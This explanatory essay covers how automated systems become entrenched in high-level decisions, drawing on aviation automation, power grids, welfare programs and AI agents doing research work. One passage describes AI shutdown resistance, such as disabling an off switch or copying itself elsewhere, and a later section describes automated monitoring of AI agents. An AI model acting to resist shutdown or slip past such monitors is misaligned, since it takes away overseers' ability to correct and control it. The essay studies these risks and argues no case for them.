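# How automated systems become entrenched in high-level decisions, and why their role is hard to reverse

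## What it means for an automated system to be entrenched

An automated system is software or a machine that carries out a task or makes a choice without a person doing each step. Autopilots, credit-scoring programs and chatbots are all examples, whether or not they use machine learning. Early systems did narrow numerical work, such as holding an aircraft at a given altitude. Some systems now rank benefit claimants, approve loans and help choose military targets, and some of these have proved hard to remove from those roles. Scholars of technology call this entrenchment, and since the 1970s they have argued over how it happens and how far people can reverse it.

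Many cars can parallel park by themselves. A driver who distrusts the feature can switch it off and park by hand, losing only a little convenience. A welfare agency would find it much harder to stop using a program that it has relied on for fifteen years to work out who qualifies for a benefit and how much each person gets. The clerks who once did the calculations may have retired, the agency may have closed their offices, and the housing and tax departments may feed the program's results directly into their own systems. The agency could still switch the program off, but the next day claimants would go unpaid, work in the other two departments would stall, and nobody at the agency would know how to calculate an award by hand.

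The kind of decision matters too. A high-level decision is a choice of goals, priorities or plans, or of how to treat people, as opposed to carrying out a plan that somebody has already chosen. When a US Airways jet lost engine power over New York in January 2009, the captain chose to land in the Hudson River rather than try for a nearby airport. Cummings (2014) explains in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* that the flight-control computer on that type of Airbus then trims the plane, works out the best gliding speed and adjusts the pitch for landing, which pilots find difficult to do by hand. The computer helped carry out the captain's high-level decision, whereas the program at the welfare agency makes the high-level decision itself.

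### Who holds the decision

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, while real authority is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds that right. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew this distinction in the 1990s to describe firms, where a manager with the right to decide often signs whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes. The distinction also applies fairly well to machines. If a benefits officer must sign every award a program proposes, but has half a minute per file and no way to check the figures, the officer keeps the formal authority and the program has most of the real authority. This can happen without any change to a law or job description, so an organisation can lose real authority over a decision without anyone choosing to give it up.

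Engineers have a finer scale, the ten levels of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in 1978. The table condenses the later wording that Cummings gives.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Every decision and action |
| 2–4 | Offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion | Choosing and acting |
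| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Acts unless a person objects within a limited time | A veto against the clock |
| 7–9 | Acts first and reports afterwards: always, then only on request, then only when the computer so decides | At most, finding out what happened |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

Cummings notes that the scale mainly concerns who has the authority to make the final decision. Critics say it divides work between person and machine and leaves little room for the two to work together. It also describes a system's design, which determines only who formally decides. The benefits officer with half a minute per file formally works at level 5, but in practice the arrangement may be closer to level 7.

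At level 6, human control depends on how long people have to veto an action. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines may act on incoming data faster than people can follow, so that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

A high level of automation does not by itself make a system hard to remove. The self-parking car works near the top of the scale while it parks, but its owner can do without it. A level 4 program that only suggests an award can be nearly impossible to remove if the agency has lost every other way of deciding on one.

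### Entrenchment as cost and time

A system is entrenched when removing it from its role costs far more, or takes far longer, than not adopting it would have. Comparing removal with never having adopted the system distinguishes entrenchment from usefulness. If paying a benefit by hand takes 2,000 clerks, an agency that wants to drop its program must pay the same wages as one that never bought it, plus the cost of recruitment, training, new offices and forms, and the arrears and mistakes that build up while the new staff learn. Those extra costs, and the months or years it takes to return to manual work, are the measure of entrenchment. A driver who gives up self-parking loses something useful but faces no extra costs.

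The definition includes time as well as money because spending more money does not always save time. Even an agency with an unlimited budget has to wait for its recruits to learn the rules.

It follows that entrenchment comes in degrees, and David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy and the main theorist of the subject, treated it that way. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, explains his term "control cost" as the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be mistaken. He also looked at how long people take to discover a mistake and correct it. He studied cases including nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle, and identified signs that a technology will be slow and expensive to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and reliance on specialised infrastructure. A benefits program seems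 to show few of these signs, since an agency can copy software in minutes. The difficulty comes from the last one, because the agency and its neighbours have built so much around the program. The entry on Collingridge's term in a glossary from ISSTI, a research institute in Edinburgh, likewise describes technology as becoming embedded mainly through supporting institutions and infrastructure.

Three questions give a rough reading of how entrenched a particular system is.

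Whether a system is entrenched depends partly on whether there is a fallback, meaning the procedure, staff and equipment that can do the work when the system is off. Many organisations have a fallback on paper, but its capacity matters more than whether it exists. An agency that can issue emergency payments for two days can cope with a power cut, but not with a court order to stop using the program for a year.

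How entrenched a system is depends partly on whether people can still do the work without it. Deskilling is the loss of a person's or a workforce's ability to do a task unaided after it has been automated. It can leave a fallback whose instructions nobody is able to follow. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge counted this among the "ironies of automation" in 1983. Years of service are a poor guide to whether people have the necessary skill. Cummings observes that a pilot with thousands of trouble-free hours is less of an expert than one who has dealt with many failures in the same time.

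Another question is what else would stop if the system were switched off. Switching off self-parking affects only the car. The benefits program supplies two other departments, and each of those supplies others, so the agency cannot judge the consequences of switching it off without knowing what they would all lose. This is often the hardest of the three questions to answer, because the people who run a system may not know everyone who relies on its output. Even an agency with trained clerks and a tested manual procedure may find that it cannot switch a system off because others depend on it.

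### Withdrawal, replacement and resistance to shutdown

An organisation that "got rid of" an automated system may have either withdrawn it or replaced it. Withdrawal returns the decision to people, while replacement swaps one automated system for another and the decision stays automated. If an agency drops its supplier and installs a competitor's program, it has shown that it was not held by what economists call lock-in, where a customer cannot leave a supplier even for a better product. It has not shown that people could take the decision back, because a product can be easy to replace even when its role is deeply automated. The switch may also have made withdrawal harder, if the new program has more connections to other departments and runs with fewer staff.

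Entrenchment also differs from shutdown resistance, a problem discussed in AI safety in which a system itself works against people trying to shut it down, for example by disabling the off switch or copying itself to another computer. An old payroll program doesn't resist shutdown, but nobody stops it because thousands of people expect their wages on Friday. Conversely, an experimental system might interfere with its own shutdown even if nobody's daily work depended on it. The two problems need largely different remedies. A reliable off switch would stop the payroll program but leave workers unpaid. Trained staff and a working fallback could help pay them, but wouldn't prevent a program from copying itself. The two problems can occur together, and a system that resisted shutdown would be far more troublesome if people also relied on it. But the thesis of gradual disempowerment, that many ordinary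 dependencies could add up to a lasting loss of human control, does not require any system to resist shutdown.

### Weizenbaum: a need that adoption creates

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, became famous in the 1960s for Eliza, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. How readily users credited it with empathy disturbed him, and he became one of the best-known critics of computers. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) includes an argument about how dependence on computers arises, which Nicholas Carr quotes at length in *Eliza's world*.

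Weizenbaum starts from the premise, which he calls "virtually a tautology", that once an organisation has worked a computer into enough of its vital parts, the computer "can no longer be factored out without fatally impairing the whole structure". He adds that American society did not need the computer to survive after the Second World War. Government, business and industry made it essential by embracing it eagerly and uncritically and rebuilding themselves with its help. He concludes that bringing computers into some complex activities may be an irreversible commitment. On his account of history, people can make that commitment without needing to.

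If Weizenbaum is right, an organisation's present dependence on a system is no evidence that it ever needed one. Elsewhere in the book he remarked that organisations often installed computers "for reasons of, say, fashion or prestige". The blog essay *computer power conserves power* (2021) quotes this remark and draws a political moral from it. Organisations might have met new demands by spreading decisions among specialised groups or by inventing new kinds of organisation, but the computer let them keep their old hierarchy and put a machine at the top. On that reading, rehiring the clerks would not recover what was lost, which was the chance to build a different kind of organisation. The argument also applies to machines that don't make decisions themselves. *The Limits of Computation*, an article on Weizenbaum's thought, points out that many systems that are now indispensable began as aids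 to human judgement and have since come to work in ways their users don't understand.

The historical premise of Weizenbaum's argument is a claim about what would have happened in the 1950s without computers, which nobody can test. The premise about integration is hard to dispute because it is close to a definition, but it doesn't help us tell how much integration is too much. Weizenbaum also qualified his claim in a way that is easy to miss. He held that computers had become indispensable to the survival of society in the particular form they had helped to give it. A society willing to change its form again could in principle do without them, given enough resources and time, so his word "irreversible" is best read as the extreme end of a scale.

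The sharpest objection to Weizenbaum's passage came after his death in 2008. In *The Machine That Made Us*, Kevin Kelly replaced "computer" with "printing" and found that the passage read just as well. Modern society built printing into everything and could not now remove it, and the same is true of writing and the alphabet. Kelly accepts Weizenbaum's whole account of entrenchment but rejects his alarm. He does not think a technology is worrying just because it is pervasive, indispensable and irreversible, and he thinks literacy and printing left people better off.

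Kelly is right that Weizenbaum's argument is missing something. Its two premises don't show that indispensability is bad, and a society might be glad that it can't do without vaccines. But the comparison with printing is weaker for machines that make high-level decisions, because the benefits program determines which claimants get paid, whereas people choose which books a press prints. When such a program is wrong, entrenchment determines how long people have to live with the error. Weizenbaum's argument therefore needs a further premise about mistakes before it becomes a warning.

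### Collingridge: early ignorance and late rigidity

Collingridge made mistakes his starting point. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he argued that people cannot foresee what a new technology will do, that they will therefore get some decisions about it wrong, and that by the time they find out they will struggle to change course. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, restates the reasoning as a formal dilemma. In outline it runs:

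1. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and must be able to change the technology.
2. While the technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot know its effects.
3. Once the technology is mature, the effects are plain, but change has become expensive, difficult and slow.
4. So people lack one of the two things they need at every stage.

Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the motor car. In 1908 anybody could have altered its design or the rules for its use, but air pollution and the trouble with lead in petrol were impossible to predict. Later generations could see the damage but could do little about it quickly.

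The third premise rests on interdependence. Other technologies grow up around a successful one, so changing it means changing them too. Collingridge also described how forecasts contribute to this process, in what he called the hedging circle. Energy planners assume generous growth in demand, just in case, and build power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more energy because it is plentiful, and the forecast appears correct. This is close to Weizenbaum's point that adoption creates the need, but Collingridge gives a mechanism one could look for in the figures.

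He advised giving up on prediction and preferring decisions that are easy to correct, a property he called corrigibility. A decision is corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does only small damage that they can soon repair. He admitted that this kind of flexibility is usually expensive. For the welfare agency, it might mean keeping some clerks in practice even though the program has made them unnecessary on ordinary days.

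Croy's main objection is that the second premise is far too strong, because knowledge of a technology's effects comes by degrees. In 1990 no one could forecast all the effects of the electric car, but people could forecast a good deal more about it than their great-grandparents could about the petrol car in 1908. Croy adds that total ignorance would undermine Collingridge's own remedy, since an agency that knows nothing about future errors cannot tell how much to spend on being able to correct them. He also argues that a pressing problem may justify a less flexible choice. He therefore proposes only that some of the options under development should always be corrigible. His argument seems right, and it weakens the excuse of ignorance for anyone automating a decision now, because an agency that buys a benefits program today can study decades of earlier ones.

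The history of leaded petrol counts against Collingridge's dilemma, which holds that a technology's harms are hard to foresee while it is new, but that it is still easy to change then. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power, and the lead case casts doubt on each. Producers began adding lead to petrol in 1922 to improve engine performance. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* reports that around the time the United States settled on the fuel in 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson told a conference that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease, and that conditions would worsen gradually. Henderson foresaw the harm while the technology was new, but he lacked the power to stop it. By the 1970s almost all the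 world's petrol contained lead.

Governments still removed leaded petrol. Our World in Data dates the first complete national ban to Japan in 1986 and the last to Algeria in 2021. According to *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), a press release from the United Nations Environment Programme, 117 countries still used leaded petrol when its campaign began in 2002. The campaign took 19 years, had to overcome local oil dealers and lead producers, and invested in refinery upgrades. An entrenched technology can therefore be changed, and Croy's formal version of the dilemma, in which late control is "not feasible", overstates the difficulty. Collingridge's phrase, "costly and slow", fits the record fairly well, since close to a century passed between the first use of leaded petrol and the last.

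In the terms used for automated systems, this change was a replacement, because refineries produced a different fuel and drivers kept their cars. The motor car itself, which was Collingridge's example, is still in use. The equivalent for the welfare agency would be to fix a known fault in its program while the software continued to decide who gets paid.

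## How automation moved from controlling machines to choosing what they do

A benefits program makes decisions about people from its first day in service. Automation in aircraft, factories and power grids began instead with devices that held a single quantity steady, and engineers took decades to extend it to routes, schedules and the use of money. It mostly moved from lower to higher levels of control because engineers build control systems in layers.

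### Layers of control

A person gives a simple control system a setpoint, a target value to reach or hold, such as an altitude or a speed. A sensor measures the actual value, and the controller acts on the difference between that value and the setpoint. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, identifies the flyball governor on steam engines as probably the first device of this kind. When the engine ran too fast, a pair of spinning balls swung outwards and partly closed the steam valve. Older machinery such as medieval clockwork repeated its motions without correcting itself. Later controllers could predict a machine's behaviour from a mathematical model, or change their own rules as conditions changed.

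Engineers can stack these loops so that each one supplies the setpoint of the one below. Suppose an aircraft is at 9,900 metres and its pilot selects 10,000. With made-up but plausible figures, the sequence runs:

1. The altitude loop finds an error of 100 metres and calls for a climb of 5 metres a second.
2. The climb loop compares that with the present rate, which is zero, and calls for the nose to rise by 3 degrees.
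3. The pitch loop moves the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail, until the nose reaches that angle.

As the aircraft climbs, the error shrinks and the top loop sets a lower climb rate. At 9,980 metres the rate is only 1 metre a second, so the aircraft levels off smoothly. The lower loops must respond faster than the upper ones, or the corrections arrive late and the aircraft pitches up and down around its target.

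When all three loops are running, the pilot chooses only the altitude. Without the top loop, the pilot would have to choose a rate of climb, and with only the bottom loop, a nose angle. Each added loop shifts the person's job from controlling how the machine moves towards deciding where it goes.

Automating one layer of control also makes the next easier to automate, because it turns the next layer's inputs into data. A pilot flying by hand judges the nose angle against the horizon and leaves no record of it. A machine can do that job only if instruments turn the angle into a signal and the machine can receive its target as a signal too. Once an aircraft is equipped this way, any device that can calculate a target can replace the person who used to select it. This is the main reason to expect automation to move up to higher-level decisions.

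In a fly-by-wire aircraft, a computer sits between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. Frosch, a General Motors vice-president, wrote in *Robots, People, and Navies* that the pilot "does not directly control anything". The pilot moves the stick to tell the computer what the craft should do, and the computer works out which surfaces to move and how far.

### From the gyroscope to the flight management computer

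The first autopilot appeared little more than a decade after the Wright brothers' first flight. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Computers in Aviation*, the engineer Elmer Sperry connected gyroscopes to an aeroplane's controls. A gyroscope is a spinning weight that keeps its orientation, which makes it a fixed reference for detecting when a wing has dropped. Sperry's autopilot held an aircraft level and on a set course with the pilot's hands off the controls. The pilot still chose the course and managed the engine.

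By the Second World War, one machine was already directing another. The Norden bombsight, a calculating device in American bombers, used the autopilot to hold the aircraft steady during bomb release. It did this for only a few minutes, and people directed the rest of the flight.

Airliners followed more gradually. The flight director, which came into use around 1950, calculates the nose and bank angles that would bring the aircraft onto a chosen path and displays them as bars on the pilot's main instrument. The pilot flies to keep the bars centred. For a time, a machine worked out the setpoint and a person carried it out. Because the calculation already existed as an electrical signal, engineers could also send it to the autopilot, and on modern airliners the same computers usually run both the flight director and the autopilot. The autothrottle adjusted engine thrust to hold a speed the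 crew had selected. A crew with this equipment could set a heading, an altitude and a speed on a panel, but they still had to work out the next heading, when to begin the descent and how much fuel would be left.

The flight management computer took over that work in the early 1980s, on airliners such as the Boeing 767 and the Airbus A310. Before departure, the crew enter the route as a list of waypoints, which are named positions, along with the aircraft's weight, cruising altitude and the forecast winds. The computer looks up the coordinates and calculates the time and fuel for each leg. For example, an aircraft with an airspeed of 820 kilometres an hour and a tailwind of 80 covers the ground at 900 kilometres an hour, so a 180-kilometre leg takes 12 minutes. At a fuel flow of 45 kilograms a minute, it burns 540 kilograms. The computer adds up the legs to get the arrival time and the fuel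 remaining, and updates both during the flight. It steers the aircraft by passing targets down to the autopilot and autothrottle. When the aircraft reaches a waypoint, the computer makes the next one active and the autopilot turns towards it.

Cockpit crews shrank as these layers accumulated. A long-distance airliner of the early 1950s might carry a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Better radios and navigation equipment replaced the navigator and radio operator. In 1981, after a long dispute involving pilots' unions, a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new jets without a flight engineer.

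The lower layers of an automated system carry out mistaken instructions as reliably as correct ones. In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 approaching Cali, in Colombia, meant to steer for a nearby radio beacon called Rozo and entered the letter R. In the computer's database that letter brought up a different beacon, near Bogotá. The lower layers, including the autopilot, worked correctly and turned the aircraft towards it. By the time the crew noticed and turned back, they were among mountains. The aircraft crashed, killing 159 people.

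### The cost index

Before departure, an aircraft's crew enters a figure called the cost index, which is the cost of time divided by the cost of fuel. The cost of time covers whatever rises with each minute in the air, such as maintenance and some crew pay. Above its most economical speed, an aircraft that flies faster arrives sooner but burns more fuel for each kilometre, and the airline's managers use the index to set how much fuel a minute is worth.

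If a minute costs the airline $20 and a kilogram of fuel costs $0.80, the index is 20 ÷ 0.80 = 25 kilograms a minute. This means the airline is willing to burn up to 25 kilograms of extra fuel to save one minute. If flying slightly faster would save 4 minutes and burn another 80 kilograms, the faster speed is better, because the fuel costs $64 and the time is worth $80. If speeding up further would save 3 more minutes and burn another 90 kilograms, the computer would not choose it, because the extra fuel would cost $72 and the time would be worth only $60.

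The general form is short. If *v* is the speed over the ground in kilometres a minute and *F(v)* is the fuel flow at that speed in kilograms a minute, then each kilometre costs

(cost of time + cost of fuel × *F(v)*) ÷ *v*.

Dividing through by the cost of fuel, which does not change which speed is cheapest, leaves

(cost index + *F(v)*) ÷ *v*.

The flight management computer finds the speed that minimizes this expression. It needs only the ratio of the two prices. An index of zero gives the speed that burns the least fuel per kilometre, and a very high index gives a speed close to the aircraft's limit. If fuel doubled to $1.60 a kilogram, the index would fall to 12.5 and the airline's aircraft would fly more slowly.

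A management trade-off has thus become one number that a pilot copies from the flight plan. Managers still make the decision, because they set the number, and pilots can select a different speed when they have reason to. But the number includes only the costs the airline chose to count. It also treats every minute as equally valuable, which is often wrong. Ten minutes' delay may cost almost nothing, while the next five make forty passengers miss their connections. Airlines can address this with dynamic cost indexing, in which software recalculates the index for a particular flight. The software then sets the number that managers used to set, and managers decide only what it should count as a cost.

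### Who can overrule whom

An automated system can move to a higher layer without becoming harder to overrule. The flight management computer works at a fairly high layer, yet a pilot can overrule it by turning a knob. Some systems at the bottom are much harder to overrule. The National Research Council uses "authority" to mean an automated system's power to carry out functions that the operator cannot override, and gives the Airbus A320 as an example. The A320's flight-control computers stop the pilot from taking the aircraft outside set limits, and the crew can get past them only by switching off some of the computers. The Boeing 777 had similar protections, but its pilots could override them.

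In collision avoidance, an automated system takes priority over the air traffic controller. Controllers keep aircraft apart using radar and radio, and airliners carry the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) as a last resort. TCAS exchanges signals with nearby aircraft about once a second and estimates the time until their closest approach. With roughly 15 to 35 seconds left, it issues an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

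On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were on crossing paths at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was working two positions alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance had taken some of his equipment out of service. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on both aircraft, instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, and the two descending aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

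German investigators reported in 2004 that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev's crew had kept descending against the TCAS instruction. They also found that the international rules and the operating instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. This weakness was known, because two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in January 2001 after one crew obeyed a controller instead of TCAS. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for air travel, made it explicit that crews must follow a TCAS instruction even when it conflicts with a controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

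Pilots are told to follow TCAS over the controller because its two instructions work as a pair, and if one crew follows the controller instead, both aircraft may move the same way. Always obeying the controller would also keep the crews consistent, but the controller may have caused the conflict, works from a radar picture that can be several seconds old, and may not know what instructions TCAS has given. These reasons hold even if machines don't have better judgement than controllers. TCAS is only at level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, since it suggests a single action and a pilot carries it out, but the rule gives it most of the real authority for those few seconds. Airbus has since gone further on some aircraft by letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, although the pilots can still disconnect it.

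### Robots and power grids

Robotics and electricity supply have similar layers, although the people above them do different work.

| | Airliner | Warehouse robots | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a value | Autopilot and autothrottle | Motor controllers for joints and wheels | Governors that steady the frequency |
| Choosing the values | Flight management computer | Path planner | Dispatch software |
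| Choosing among plans | Scheduling and cost-index software | Fleet scheduler | Market-clearing software |
| Usually left to people | The timetable and what counts as a cost | Which orders to accept and how fast to promise them | Market rules and reliability standards |

At the lowest level of a robot's control system, a controller drives each motor until a joint reaches a set angle. Path-planning software works out a series of joint angles that brings the gripper to a given position without hitting anything. Frosch explained the difference with a powered wheelchair, whose user could either signal forward, back, left or right, or point a light beam at a place and let the chair find its way there around the obstacles. In a warehouse with hundreds of mobile robots, a scheduler also picks the destinations. It decides which robot fetches which shelf and which one gives way at a crossing. A person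 could hardly do that at the same speed, partly because the robots generate position data in a form that only software can process fast enough.

On a power grid, supply has to match demand from moment to moment. If demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops below its standard 50 or 60 cycles a second, depending on the country. Governors on the generators respond within seconds, much as the flyball governor did on a steam engine. A central system then adjusts the generators' setpoints every few seconds to bring the frequency back. At a higher level, dispatch software decides how much each plant should produce, often every five minutes.

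In wholesale electricity markets, the clearing software also determines which plants run and what they earn. Suppose demand is 500 megawatts and three plants each offer 300, at $20, $40 and $90 a megawatt-hour. If the power lines can carry whatever is needed, the software takes all 300 from the cheapest plant and 200 from the second, and leaves the third idle. In most such markets, both running plants then receive $40 a megawatt-hour, the price of the last offer needed. An optimisation therefore determines an outcome worth millions of dollars a day, though people write its rules and grid operators can intervene to prevent blackouts.

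### AI agents and research work

AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as code editors to carry out tasks with many steps, have recently moved from executing specified tasks towards managing larger pieces of work. Reproducing someone else's result is one of the most basic research tasks, because people have already chosen the question, the method and the standard of success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of this ability called CORE-Bench, in which a model receives a published paper's data and code and must rerun the analysis to check the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had effectively mastered the test fifteen months later.

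Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has also tried to measure how much of its own research and development the models carry out. It introduced the measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, in September 2026. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. On more than 90% of the work, AI at least "collaborates", which is the level below "leads".

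The terms come from a scale of 0 to 5 in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At level 4, "leads", AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At level 5, AI works autonomously, with little or no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, this would mean an AI system finding a problem and then developing, testing and deploying a solution by itself. Anthropic reported none of its measured areas at this level.

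The rise in six months is large enough that it probably reflects a real change, but the 26% figure is uncertain. Epoch AI called its own ratings on the scale "quite subjective". Anthropic applied the scale to internal records, including Slack messages, and chose both the records and the method. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced.

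Another difficulty is that the index measures how much of a task the AI does, not how high-level the task is. If an engineer asks Claude to find out why a training run crashed, and Claude does most of the work, that can count as leading even though people decided to train the model and chose how. Epoch AI's list also includes tasks that call for research judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe. A total of 26% could come mostly from repairs or partly from choices of direction, with very different implications for human control.

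METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic's AI development for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found human researchers remained in control and that much of the acceleration came from their use of AI as an assistant. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a response that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that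 METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Supervision of these agents has also become layered. Raj reports that in August about 30,000 of them were working at any moment on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached people. Engineers still approve the results of tasks that Claude leads, but software does nearly all the monitoring of individual actions. People's control over those actions therefore depends heavily on how well the software picks the 50 transcripts.

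### Where the climb has stopped

Airliners have been able to land automatically in passenger service since the 1960s. An emergency system now available for some small aircraft chooses an airport and lands the plane if the pilot collapses. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, writing for the 2003 centennial of the Wright brothers' flight, thought that fully automatic operation was not far off and that pilots might become unnecessary. More than twenty years later, American and European rules still require at least two pilots on a passenger jet.

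Manufacturers and airlines have pressed for a modest change called extended minimum-crew operations. On long flights, one of two pilots could rest during the cruise while the other flew alone, so the airline would not need the third or fourth pilot it now carries. A study commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and published in 2025 found that, with current cockpits, nobody could adequately show such flights to be as safe as those with two pilots at the controls. The lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep, a colleague woken in an emergency would be groggy, and nobody would cross-check the lone pilot's actions. The agency did not go ahead with rules to allow single-pilot cruising, and turned to how better cockpit technology could help two pilots.

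Airlines still fly with a second pilot because much of that pilot's value lies outside the routine work that computers took over. The National Research Council made a similar point about air traffic control in 1997, when it judged that automation was far from able to do the whole job, especially detecting and responding to its own failures. Handling events that no designer foresaw is hard to reduce to a setpoint for a machine to maintain. Pilots' value as a backup depends on their keeping their manual skills, however, and the second pilot's position may not be permanent, since unions once defended the flight engineer on safety grounds too and airlines now fly without one.

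### Does each step lead to the next?

In a strong version of the layered account, automating one layer causes the next to be automated. The history of aircraft automation fits this well up to the cost index. The flight director's calculations could drive the autopilot, and the flight management computer could then command the autopilot. But a sequence like this is easy to pick out after it has succeeded, and other cases fit badly.

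Carmakers have sold cruise control since 1958. It automated holding a speed, but for decades drivers still steered and decided when to brake. Cruise control produced data only about speed, while automating steering and braking required data about lanes, pedestrians and other cars, which had to come from cameras, radar and much better software. Automating one layer of control provides the next with data about the machine itself, which is enough only if the next decision depends mainly on the machine, as it largely does when an airliner is cruising.

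High-level decisions can also be automated without first automating lower-level tasks. Ride-hailing software relied on data from drivers' phones to match them with passengers and set fares, while people did all the driving. Credit-scoring programs rely on borrowers' payment records to rank applicants, with no automated machinery beneath them. Most automation of decisions about people probably did not start with automatic control at a lower level.

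The electricity industry shows how much can depend on politics. Utilities used computers to divide output among their power plants at the lowest cost decades before most of them faced a wholesale market. England and Wales created such a market in 1990 because the government had decided to privatise the industry. Dispatch software made a market easier to run, but it had coexisted for years with planning by public bodies and regulated monopolies.

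In air traffic control, automation supplied information, but people kept making the decisions. The National Research Council observed that most early automation there gathered, stored and updated information. It described the electronic version of controllers' paper flight strips as a first step and a tool for spacing aircraft on final approach as a more advanced one. It expected the most ambitious new tools to assist and possibly replace controllers' planning. Nearly thirty years later, human controllers still direct aircraft.

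The evidence supports a weaker claim. Automating one layer makes the next easier to automate, but somebody must also be able to express the goal as something a machine can calculate, and whoever is responsible must accept the result. The cost index met both conditions easily, because airlines already counted fuel and time in money, and a poor choice of speed wastes only a little of one or the other. Removing a pilot has so far met neither condition.

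The National Research Council says that once a machine has wholly taken over a function, "the reallocation of function is permanent" and people stop thinking of it as automation. This happened with the electric starter that replaced the hand crank in cars. The remark comes from a discussion of how to define automation and is not a finding about how often organisations reverse it. The claim is most convincing for the lowest layers, because everything above relies on them. The F-16 fighter is the extreme case. Its designers made it unstable to improve its manoeuvrability, and it carries three computers because it would fly out of control if they failed, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission explains, so no pilot could take over their job. People can sometimes take back a higher-level decision and keep the automation underneath. For example, an airline pilot who rejects the flight management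 computer's speed can select another one on a panel, and the autothrottle will hold it.

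## How a recommendation becomes the decision

An airline pilot and a benefits officer both have the formal authority to overrule a machine, but the officer often lacks the information needed to use that authority. The pilot can check the flight management computer's speed against the fuel gauges, the weather and the clock. The officer may have only the machine's proposed award, and would have to work it out again to learn whether it is wrong.

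### Authority without information

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) traces the gap between formal and real authority to information. In its model, a boss and a subordinate must choose one project from several that look identical until somebody investigates. At least one would do serious damage, so a boss who knows nothing would rather do nothing than pick blindly. If she investigates successfully, she chooses the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposed. If she learns nothing, she can still refuse his proposal, but she approves it if their aims are not too far apart, because she has no better alternative.

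Write *B* for what the best project is worth to the boss, *E* for the chance that she finds out which one it is, and *e* for the chance that the subordinate has a proposal. Suppose his favourite project is worth, on average, a fraction *α* of the best one to her. Before counting the cost of her own effort, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

Knowing therefore gains her (1 − *eα*)*B* compared with not knowing. The better the subordinate's proposals are, the less she gains by checking them.

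For a program that always produces a recommendation, *e* is 1, and *α* is the share of a correct decision's value that remains if the reviewer simply follows the program. Suppose a correct award is worth $200 to the agency, a wrong one is worth nothing, and the program is right in 80% of cases. A check then gains $40 on average (20% of $200). If it takes 12 minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour, it costs $12 and is worth doing. If the supplier raises the program's accuracy to 95%, one award in twenty is still wrong, but a sensible agency stops checking because a check now gains only $10 on average and still costs $12.

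Nobody in this example is lazy or careless, but the $200 covers only the agency's loss. A family that cannot pay its rent because of a wrong award would put a much higher value on having it checked.

Overload has a similar effect because each check takes time from other work, and an urgent decision may leave no time for one. In a firm, the loss of control is partly offset because a subordinate whom the boss rarely overrules has more reason to look for good projects. Less oversight doesn't improve software's work in this way, so an agency that relies on software loses control without getting that benefit.

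### Four hundred cases in a day

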